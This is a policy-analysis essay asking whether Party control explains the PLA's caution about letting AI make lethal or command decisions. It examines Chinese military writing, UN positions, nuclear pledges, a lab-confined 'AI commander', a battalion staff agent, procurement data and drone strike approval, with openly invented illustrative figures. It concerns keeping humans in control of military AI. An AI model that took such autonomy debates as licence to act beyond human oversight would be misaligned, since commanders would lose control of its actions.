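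Responsibility is a more lasting reason, because even a program that never made a mistake could not answer for a war crime or a lost battle. Liu Kui, of the PLA's Army Command College in Nanjing, wrote that because AI models cannot take responsibility, their users must understand the models' limits and set clear rules on who is accountable. But accountability does not always require a person to approve each shot. In 2018 the legal scholar Chen Cong proposed that when an air defense system decides too quickly for people to take part, its developer should be liable. Chen also proposed that where people and machines decide together, the people should answer for human error, and that where AI only gives advice, the commander should answer for everything.

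Responsibility is also the reason closest to the Party-control argument, whose first premise is that the Party controls the PLA by supervising and punishing people. When a PLA writer says that only a human can be responsible, that human is usually an officer whom a party committee can discipline. An American officer can also lose his career, but he is responsible to his superiors and to military courts. Chinese and American statements about responsibility may therefore look identical in translation but refer to different institutions. This would support the Party-control argument only if PLA writers said that responsibility to the Party is what matters, and Lim found writers tying responsibility to the commander's role in war.

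Law and ethics appear less often. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found ethical issues in 11 of the 52 articles they studied. The writers worried about machines that could not tell civilians from soldiers, and about operators who treated killing as a video game. Some of the criticism is aimed at the United States. One article claimed that a third of the people American drones had killed in recent years were civilians. In 2025, the PLA criticized Google for loosening its restrictions on military AI and warned the United States against "opening Pandora's box". A writer can condemn American drones without wanting limits on Chinese ones, so these passages are the least reliable guide to what the PLA will do.

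### What Washington and Beijing promise

Comparing the official positions of the US and Chinese governments does not isolate the Party's influence either. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, reissued in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It neither bans weapons that choose their own targets nor requires a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must approve most new weapons that would select and attack targets without further human action, once before development and again before use in the field. Some defenses against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if a human operator supervises them.

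China has set out its position in papers for United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons. In the 2018 paper, as summarized by Pollpeter and Kerrigan, China supported banning only "fully autonomous lethal weapon systems", meaning those that operate with no human control. It called arms control in this field "very complex" and opposed restricting the development of AI because civilians use the technology so widely. Under its narrow definition, fully autonomous weapons must, among other things, be impossible to stop once started and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. In a 2022 paper, China distinguished these "unacceptable" weapons from "acceptable" ones, which may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them at any time.

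This leaves China room to call the twenty drones hunting missile boats acceptable if an officer ashore can recall them, even if nobody looks at a single boat before the drones strike. The American directive would probably require senior officials to review the same drones. Both governments say they want people to remain in control, but both leave themselves free to build weapons that fire without human approval.

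Chinese diplomats in Geneva would have no reason to mention political commissars, even if commissars were the real explanation for Chinese caution. The UN papers are more useful as evidence against a strong form of the Party-control argument. A leadership unwilling to let machines decide might have proposed a broad ban, which would also have restrained the Americans. China instead proposed a ban so narrow that it would barely affect its own weapons. This suggests that Beijing wanted to keep the option of using such weapons, though it may have wanted the option without intending to use it.

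*Advancing human control of military AI*, a Brookings article from September 2026, offers an American and a Chinese perspective on steps that both countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. If both sides can accept the phrase "human control", its appearance in a Chinese text reveals little about what makes the PLA different.

### A sentence that both explanations predict

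A statement that the commander must make the final decision does little to settle why the PLA is cautious. Suppose, as an invented example, that an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Party control is an important reason, and that otherwise the only reasons are unreliable software, responsibility and law. She then reads the statement in a *PLA Daily* article on AI.

If Party control matters, she might expect to find that sentence in 90 percent of such articles. If it does not, she might still expect it in 80 percent, because the other reasons also lead writers to say it. Finding the sentence should therefore raise her confidence in the Party-control explanation only slightly, from 50 percent to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 percent.

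A sentence that gave the Party as the reason would be far more useful. Suppose a writer said that a person must approve each strike so that the Party's authority extends to the weapon. The analyst might expect this in 20 percent of articles if Party control matters and in only 1 percent if it doesn't, since even then a writer might add it as a political flourish. The table applies the same calculation to both sentences and to an article that doesn't give the Party reason.

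| What the analyst reads (illustrative figures) | How often, if Party control is an important reason | How often, if it is not | Her confidence afterwards, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The commander must make the final decision" | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| A person must approve strikes so that the Party's authority reaches the weapon | 20% | 1% | 95% |
| No such Party reason anywhere in the article | 80% | 99% | 45% |

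One article without the Party reason lowers her confidence only slightly. If she read 20 independent articles and none gave the Party reason, her confidence would fall to about 1 percent. But articles in *PLA Daily* are not independent, because the CMC controls the newspaper. Twenty articles that follow the approved line may be little more evidence than one. For the same reason, the 153 articles that defended the commander's authority in 2025 are not 153 separate pieces of evidence.

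None of these surveys counts how often "the commander decides" appears in comparable foreign publications, such as the US Army's professional journals. Without that count, nobody can know whether the Party makes the phrase more common in China. Bresnick and Takagi both notice that Chinese and American doubts are alike, but neither measures how often writers on each side express them.

### Assumed or unprintable

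A defender of the Party-control argument can reply that Chinese military writers don't mention Party control as a motive because it is too obvious or too dangerous to state. Both explanations are plausible.

One explanation is that every PLA officer knows that the Party commands the gun, so an article on AI need not repeat it. Metcalf suggested something similar about his sources on military AI ethics, though PLA writing on ethics in general mentions the Party constantly. Lim's ratio also implies that perhaps one article uses the language of Party control for every 20 or 30 that use operational language, which would be odd if the subject went without saying.

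In the second version, writers want to mention the motive but cannot. Bresnick warns that self-censorship may affect what Chinese experts write and that censors may remove entire publications. Lim acknowledges that this may be why the newspaper never links the purges to bad data.

Censorship can explain why nobody writes that Party leaders fear software will weaken their grip on the army. It does not explain why so few writers defend human control as a matter of Party principle. A sentence such as "The Party's absolute leadership must extend to intelligent weapons" could be printed in Beijing, and writing it could help a political officer's career. One possible explanation is that the editors treat AI as a technical subject and send political essays to other pages. A researcher could check this by reading what is published there about AI.

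Either version of the reply has a drawback. If the analyst accepts that a PLA writer would almost never give the Party as the reason, even if it were the true one, the 20 percent in her table falls to 1 percent, the same figure as when Party control doesn't matter. A thousand articles that never mention the Party would then leave her at 50 percent, but so would an article that does mention it. The newspapers therefore can't be evidence for the argument or against it.

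An analyst who explains the silence this way would then have to give up many of the usual quotations. She could not also cite "humans must make the final decision" as proof that the Party is holding its officers back. That sentence would be no stronger as evidence than it is in the table, where it raised her confidence from 50 percent to 53.

The Party-control argument could still be tested if its defenders said in advance which people they expect the PLA to keep in the decision. Unreliable software needs someone competent to check it, and the law requires someone who can be held accountable. A well-trained captain acting alone could meet either need. Only the Party-control argument gives the PLA a reason to also require the commissar's signature, or a party committee vote, before anyone widens the limits on a weapon that already works.

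## What the PLA buys, tests and fields

If Party control makes the PLA reluctant to let machines decide, its purchases and experiments should show some of that reluctance, such as command software that does not send an order until a commissar has signed in. Purchases and experiments are usually better evidence than newspaper essays, because an army that pays for a system probably wants to use it. But outsiders see only part of what the PLA does, and they see least of its nuclear forces.

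### What Biden and Xi said about nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi promised in Peru in November 2024 to maintain human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the American account quoted by Jingdong Yuan (2026) in *China and AI-Military Integration*, a paper for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network. The two leaders also stressed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

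This is a political statement without inspections or penalties, and Biden left office two months after making it. It also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States went further in a joint statement that stressed human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" that decision.

Suppose Chinese warning software mistakes debris from a broken satellite for 40 incoming warheads. An officer passes the warning to Xi, who has 15 minutes to decide, believes it and orders a counterstrike. Xi has kept the promise he made in Peru, because a human made the decision. The French, British and American wording would also have required a person to keep control of the assessment behind that decision.

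The Party gives up nothing by promising human control over nuclear use, because the chairman responsibility system already reserves that decision for Xi. In practice, human control means his control. He could have made the same promise whether he feared losing political control, feared bad software or wanted a successful summit.

Yuan found that Chinese specialists on nuclear command place little trust in AI and want to keep people at the center of nuclear command. They fear errors that nobody can predict or explain, miscalculation by leaders who have too little time, escalation caused by corrupted data, and the dangers of autonomous weapons in general. Yuan thinks the Chinese debate resembles the Western one.

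The Chinese government came closer to giving a political reason in its November 2025 arms control white paper. It wrote that people should keep control of weapons that use AI "to prevent unauthorized actions". A Party that feared a general might launch missiles on his own authority would want this, but so would any government with nuclear weapons.

Yuan reports another Chinese worry, that American AI could find the launchers and submarines China needs for retaliation. This could push the PLA towards more automation. Leaders who expected to lose those forces in a first attack would be tempted to launch as soon as they were warned of one, and a system fast enough for that would leave people little part in the decision. Beijing has called for agreements banning AI-enabled attacks on each other's strategic forces, which would reduce the pressure to automate.

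Yuan found very little public information about China's warning and command networks, so it is unknown how much AI they already contain. Chinese officials and scholars express reluctance in writing to automate nuclear decisions, but outsiders cannot check this against the equipment. Another nuclear power would look much the same from outside. China's refusal to sign wider pledges no longer sets it apart either. It did not join an international declaration on responsible military AI in 2024, and neither China nor the United States joined another in February 2026.

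### A supreme commander in a laboratory

In 2024 engineers at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang revealed that they had built a "virtual commander". According to Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, the program imitates a human commander's experience, thinking and personality, including the flaws. In large computer wargames it has supreme authority over forces from every branch of the PLA. The college confines it to the laboratory.

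Chen, a reporter for the South China Morning Post, connects this confinement with Party control. Chen writes that China forbids AI to lead the armed forces, then cites the principle that the Party commands the gun and the rule that only the CMC may mobilize the PLA. Chen offers this explanation in the reporter's own voice and attributes a blander view to the research team, led by the senior engineer Jia Chenxing. The team thought that military AI held both potential and risk, and that its project offered a "viable" solution. Jia may well agree with Chen, but the passage is not evidence of how the engineers explain the confinement.

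The rule about mobilization would stop a colonel, as well as software, from sending the PLA into action. It doesn't establish whether the CMC, after starting an operation, could order its brigades to follow a program's instructions.

Any army would probably keep such a program in a laboratory. No army is known to have put software in charge of a joint campaign, and a program that wins wargames may have learned only the quirks of the game. The decision to copy human flaws also suggests that the program is meant to play the general while staff officers practice, since those flaws would be unwelcome in a program meant to replace one.

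Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, describes a more ambitious purpose for such simulations: training forces that have no experience of war and producing data for an eventual "command brain". She writes that PLA researchers regard AI-enabled battlefield command as the next development, though a distant one. If she is right, the laboratory commander may be an early step towards software that commands real forces, and the PLA is waiting to use such software rather than refusing to.

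Nouwens, of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, also gives the Party-control argument some support. She lists political risk among the main obstacles to AI-enabled command, along with bias, unreliability and shortages of talent and trustworthy data. But she also thinks that if corruption persists among senior officers, the leadership could turn to AI-enabled command to get around disloyalty. Political fear therefore gives the PLA reason both to hold back and to go ahead, as in Kania's account of 2017.

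So the reluctance is visible at the command level, but not its cause, and a foreign army with the same program would probably treat the program the same way.

### An assistant for the battalion

PLA researchers have been less cautious about staff work. On March 12, 2026, a team led by Bo Huang of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology published a paper on an AI agent for battalion headquarters in *Command Control and Simulation*, apparently the same journal that carried Jia's paper. The agent's design and test are known mainly through press accounts such as CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026).

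The agent uses large language models to read battlefield reports as they arrive. It ranks them by importance, filters out noise, combines fragments from several sources and shows the commander what information is still missing. An experienced staff officer does much the same when he reads through radio messages and tells his commander that nobody has heard from the left flank for an hour.

Huang's team tested the agent in a simulated landing on a defended beach and compared it with five military experts who had served an average of 12 years and had researched amphibious warfare. With the agent, the command team completed its cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting 43 percent faster than before. When jamming disrupted communications, the agent recalled vital data with more than 90 percent accuracy, which the experts could not match.

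These results are weaker than the headline suggests. The 43 percent figure compares a team that had the agent with one that did not, so it doesn't show that software outperformed a commander. The figure is also ambiguous. If the cycle used to take 10 minutes, a 43 percent cut in time would bring it to 5.7 minutes, while a 43 percent increase in speed would bring it to 7. Five experts are a small group, and experience in amphibious research is different from experience commanding a battalion. Unsurprisingly, a program that stores every message retains more of them than a tired officer does. CW Pakistan does not report the number of trials or whether the faster decisions were better.

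It is also unclear whether any battalion uses the agent. The researchers had built it into a command information platform, but they tested it in a simulation. The South China Morning Post, in a report excerpted in 1001rss' *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone*, says the PLA is "reportedly" deploying a system designed to work alongside battalion commanders.

Such stories may be unreliable. In January 2024 the same newspaper, relying on a paper in the same journal, reported that a PLA laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models. Baidu, which makes one of those models, lost 11.5 percent of its value in a day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* disputes that the paper showed any such link. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, says that organizations that develop or sell AI for Chinese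 military intelligence have an incentive to exaggerate how well it works.

Even if software reliably cut drafting time by 43 percent, a PLA headquarters would save less time overall than that figure suggests. In the example of the floating bridge, the staff needed 15 minutes to draft a plan and the party committee needed 20 more. With the software, the staff would finish in about 8.5 minutes and the whole process would take 28.5 minutes instead of 35, a saving of only 18 percent. As staff work gets faster, the committee's 20 minutes become a larger part of the total, so better software would make the delay from dual command more noticeable.

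The battalion agent is one of several Chinese military AI projects. In August 2026, China unveiled a planning system for mass air strikes that helps commanders and pilots rank targets and allocate resources, according to Semafor's *China's military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026). Chinese researchers are also building software that makes the decisions itself inside wargames. In *Construction Approach of LLM-empowered Tactical Wargame* (2026), Liu, Dong and colleagues proposed combining large language models with older methods, such as fixed decision rules and learning by trial and error, because the older programs were expensive to build and adapted poorly. In *Dynamic Task Planning* (2026), Liu, Ma and Zhang tested a planner built around a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The planner breaks a battlefield task into smaller ones and revises the plan as the situation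 changes.

The PLA shows no reluctance here, at least in its research. American officers are doing similar work. An article in Small Wars Journal describes a two-week exercise in which 61 students played the staff of the 25th Infantry Division and used an AI agent that worked from the same doctrine and documents as they did. The PLA might still differ in how it reviews plans, since party committees and commissars also review them, but none of the published accounts indicates whether a plan drafted by software goes through fewer reviews.

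### Nine thousand requests

Procurement documents give a broader view than single experiments. A request for proposals, or tender, describes what the PLA wants and invites companies to offer it, and an award notice names the winner. Researchers at CSET have studied both.

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. According to CSET, they found that China's established defense companies still led the field. Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US* reports that 1,560 organizations won at least one award and 338 won more than one, so about four in five winners won only once. Companies and institutes from outside the traditional defense sector play a growing role, and won 764 contracts by the study's count.

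The PLA buys from hundreds of organizations with which it had little previous connection, which counts against a simple version of the Party-control argument. A leadership that feared losing control of the army's software would presumably want a few trusted suppliers. Even the CMC buys from newcomers. China:Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* lists the commission's own science and technology body among the customers of the software company DataExa. But most of what a new supplier sells may be harmless, and the PLA could vet a company as thoroughly as it vets an officer. The award notices don't show how the PLA decides which suppliers to trust.

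Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They had a language model translate the requests, then read a large subset themselves, checking the original Chinese. They concentrated on command, communications, intelligence and targeting. The requests also provided the material for their *Foreign Affairs* article of March 2026.

The PLA wanted software for almost every stage of headquarters work. In one request, it sought help for commanders with "programmatic planning" in response to major events at home and abroad. In another, it asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Other requests involved predicting political unrest, translating Ukrainian documents and finding submarines by sound. Budgets were mostly small, and many projects had deadlines of three to six months, which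 suggests that the PLA was experimenting and expected some projects to fail.

The targeting requests are the most relevant to delegation. The American military divides targeting into six steps:

- find the target
- fix its location and identity
- track it
- choose a weapon and a time
- attack
- assess the damage

Probasco and colleagues found that most requests concerned finding, fixing and tracking targets, and a few concerned assessing damage. Hardly any covered choosing or firing a weapon. A supporter of the Party-control argument could take this as a sign that the PLA buys software for everything except the decision to kill.

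It may only reflect which documents the researchers could see. The collection excludes classified requests and contains none for major weapons. The researchers also set aside most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles, which they plan to analyze separately. A missile's firing software would normally come with the missile, so it is unlikely to appear in a small public tender for image recognition.

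A tender also describes equipment but seldom covers who or what has the authority to use it. Two brigades could buy identical copies of the system that controls 80 aircraft, and one could require an officer to approve every strike while the other let the aircraft fire on their own. Both tenders would list the same number of aircraft, range and radio delay.

The number of aircraft doesn't show whether machines will decide what to strike, either. If each aircraft finds a possible target every 10 minutes and an officer needs 30 seconds to judge it, 80 aircraft produce 40 minutes of work every 10 minutes. Four officers could judge every target if they worked without a break. If a commander and a commissar both had to judge each one, it would take eight officers.

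In another request, the PLA asked for software to support "human or agent scheduling" in simulations, so that either a person or a program could assign the tasks. A request for a separate login for the political officer, or a lock that only a party committee could release, would be far better evidence of Party control. But the specifications that Probasco and colleagues quote for command systems are about data, delay and the number of machines.

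The Party's concern with control is easier to see in another group of requests. One was for software that would score people and issue warnings about them based on the dangerous websites they had registered on, such as gambling and loan sites that could expose them to extortion. Several others were for monitoring anyone who tried to reach foreign content. The researchers could not tell whether the people to be monitored were PLA personnel. If they were, the Party would be using AI to supervise its soldiers more closely, which would support the first premise of the Party-control argument but not the second.

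The researchers could not tell whether the PLA adopted any of the systems or how well they worked. An earlier CSET study estimated that the PLA was spending roughly as much on AI as the US military. Because China's defense budget is much smaller, equal spending would mean that a larger share of it went to AI. That estimate is evidence against a general aversion to military AI, but an army could spend heavily on software that only gives advice.

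### Who approves a strike

The Party-control argument makes its clearest prediction about weapons, because an armed drone that fires without approval removes an officer from the decision. The PLA has many uncrewed systems. It showed its GJ-11 stealth attack drone at the National Day parade in 2019, and in 2022 Xi told the Party congress to speed up the development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". Yuan lists military vehicles that can drive themselves on support missions, robot dogs that run on DeepSeek's models, and uncrewed craft for land, air and underwater use.

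There is little public evidence about how much authority the PLA's drones and robot dogs have to fire. Chen writes that those at the front are receiving more freedom of movement and "the power to fire", while command at headquarters stays in human hands. If that is accurate, the PLA gives machines more autonomy at the front than at headquarters, much as the officers from the Academy of Military Science proposed in 2019. But Chen names no unit or regulation, and "the power to fire" could mean that a drone chooses its target or only that it carries a gun.

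A 2025 Defense One article on the Intelligent Precision Strike System, made by the state-owned arms manufacturer Norinco, is similarly vague. The system is part of a PLA effort to combine data from many units into "dynamic kill networks", in which any sensor could guide any weapon. The article says the PLA has autonomous capabilities that "blur the line between human oversight and machine execution". This could mean that nobody approves the strike, or that an officer approves it after software has chosen the target, the weapon and the moment. Party leaders would see a large difference, since they could punish the officer in the second case.

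It is unclear from either account who approves a strike, or whether anyone must, so any reluctance to let machines decide cannot be observed in the case of armed drones. An approval button in a captured Chinese control station would be some evidence, but mainly about that model and the settings its last user had chosen.

Air defense is easier to judge. Warships of many navies, including China's, carry radar-directed guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. The PLA does not appear reluctant to let machines decide here, which we should expect even if the Party-control argument is right, because the Party gives up so little political control by using these guns.

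Some outside analysts think the PLA is holding back. In Military Times' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026), Sophie Wushuang Yi of Tsinghua University describes a "cautious official posture" on military AI. The article appeared shortly after an announcement about AI aboard one of China's newest frigates, and the analysts it quotes think China is choosing its projects carefully and does not expect to match the United States soon. Yi points to Chinese academics who openly admit what China cannot yet do. Because this caution is about ability, it should fade as the technology improves.

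The comparison with the United States has also shifted. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, some of the Chinese projects resemble American ones, such as the Replicator program for fielding cheap uncrewed weapons quickly. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy on January 9, 2026, declaring that moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly.

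In the inequality V > R + L + P, the invented totals on the right-hand side were 7 for the Americans and 6 for the PLA. If the new strategy cut the American figure for legal objections from 4 to 2, the American total would fall to 5 and the Americans would delegate first, even though nothing in China had changed. An observer in 2026 who saw the PLA lagging might blame Party control for a gap that a change in American policy had created.

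The table sets the levels side by side, with the missing fact that would do most to show whether the Party is the reason.

| Decision | Is reluctance visible in Chinese conduct? | Would another military look different? | What outsiders cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using nuclear weapons | Yes in statements, but the systems are unobservable | Hardly, though Western governments promise more on paper | How far software shapes the warnings that reach Xi |
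| Commanding troops | Yes, since the "AI commander" stays in a laboratory | Probably not | Whether the college would release it if it became reliable |
| Staff work | No | No, the US Army runs similar experiments | Whether the commissar still reviews a plan that software drafted |
| Strikes by armed drones | Unobservable | Unknown, though the US publishes its approval rules | Who sets the drones' limits and who approves the strike |
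| Last-second defense against missiles | No | No | Which officer may switch the gun to automatic |

Reluctance appears only in the two rows where every government has strong reasons to be careful. The fourth row could distinguish the PLA from other militaries, but it is the one outsiders can't fill in.

### The Party also has to win

The PLA's purchases and experiments suggest that the third premise of the Party-control argument, that Party leaders value their hold on the PLA more than speed, is too simple. The PLA wants speed badly enough to ask thousands of suppliers for it. The US Defense Department, as cited by Probasco and colleagues, thinks that China's way of war probably rests on "system destruction", which means paralyzing an enemy by hitting its communications, sensors and command posts. A force that fights this way has to find the vulnerable points before they move. It also has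 to expect attacks on its own communications, and a drone that must wait for approval is useless once its radio is jammed.

The journalist Liu (2026) reports that the *PLA Daily* writer who urged faster adoption of AI after the campaign against Iran thought AI-driven warfare had reached a "turning point". The writer believed this was the first time AI had been part of the whole cycle of operations, from analyzing intelligence to choosing targets, planning strikes and assessing the results.

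The objection to the third premise is that control and victory both help the Party stay in power, since either a disloyal army or a lost war could remove it. An example with invented numbers shows how the two dangers might be weighed. Suppose the Party would lose a war over Taiwan 50 percent of the time if people approved every strike and 40 percent of the time if machines decided more, and that half of all defeats would bring the leadership down. Suppose also that letting machines decide more raises the chance of a fatal loss of political control from 1 percent to 3 percent.

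In wartime, cautious leaders have about a 26 percent chance of losing power, 25 percent from defeat and 1 percent from loss of control. If they delegate to machines, the chance is about 23 percent, with 20 percent from defeat and 3 percent from loss of control. Leaders who cared only about keeping power would delegate. In peacetime they can't lose a war, so their risk is 1 percent if they are cautious and 3 percent if they delegate, and they would keep people in charge.

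Different figures could easily reverse the result. If delegation improved the chance of victory by only 2 points, it would reduce the danger from defeat by 1 point but add 2 points of danger from loss of control, so caution would be better even in war. Still, the example shows why peacetime behavior is a poor guide. A Party with these priorities would develop software that can command or fire, test it in laboratories and simulations, and keep it switched off. An army waiting for better software would behave much the same way, and so would one that had refused on principle but wanted to study what its enemies might do.

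### Limits set in advance

The Party might avoid choosing between control and speed by approving the drones' limits days before a battle, which would fit the *PLA Daily* formula "humans plan and AI executes". According to DT Next, the writer who used that formula also complained that AI works only within predefined boundaries. A general who needs a clever response to an ambush would see this as a weakness, but it might be what most appeals to a Party secretary who wants no surprises.

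This reply to the objection works well for targets that planners can describe exactly. A radar station at known coordinates will look much the same on the day of the attack as it did when the committee voted, so nobody loses control by letting a missile find it without further approval. With moving targets in crowded places, control conflicts with effectiveness instead of speed.

In a hypothetical case, the drones that hunt missile boats face 50 enemy boats hiding among 1,000 fishing vessels. Under tight limits, the drones may attack only a boat that is moving fast, using a military radar and heading for the Chinese fleet. They find 30 of the 50 and hit one fishing vessel by mistake. Under loose limits, they may attack anything with the right shape and size. They find 45 and hit 20 fishing vessels. The drones act equally fast under both sets of limits, and a committee can approve either in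 advance, but it has to choose between letting 15 more missile boats through and hitting 19 more civilian vessels.

During a standoff in which nobody has fired, sinking one fishing vessel could start a war the Party did not want, so the tight limits are the obvious choice. Once the fleet is under attack, the 15 boats matter more. The leaders would therefore want both sets of limits ready, along with a rule about who may switch between them. If only the CMC may switch, the drones could spend the first hours of a war under peacetime limits while the request goes up and the answer comes back. If a frigate captain may switch, Beijing has delegated the most important decision to a person rather than a machine.

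Limits set in advance also go out of date. If an enemy works out that the drones ignore slow boats, it will slow its boats down, and the party committee must then meet and vote again. Setting limits in advance therefore gives the Party both speed and control only while the battle resembles the plan, and decisions are delayed again when it doesn't.
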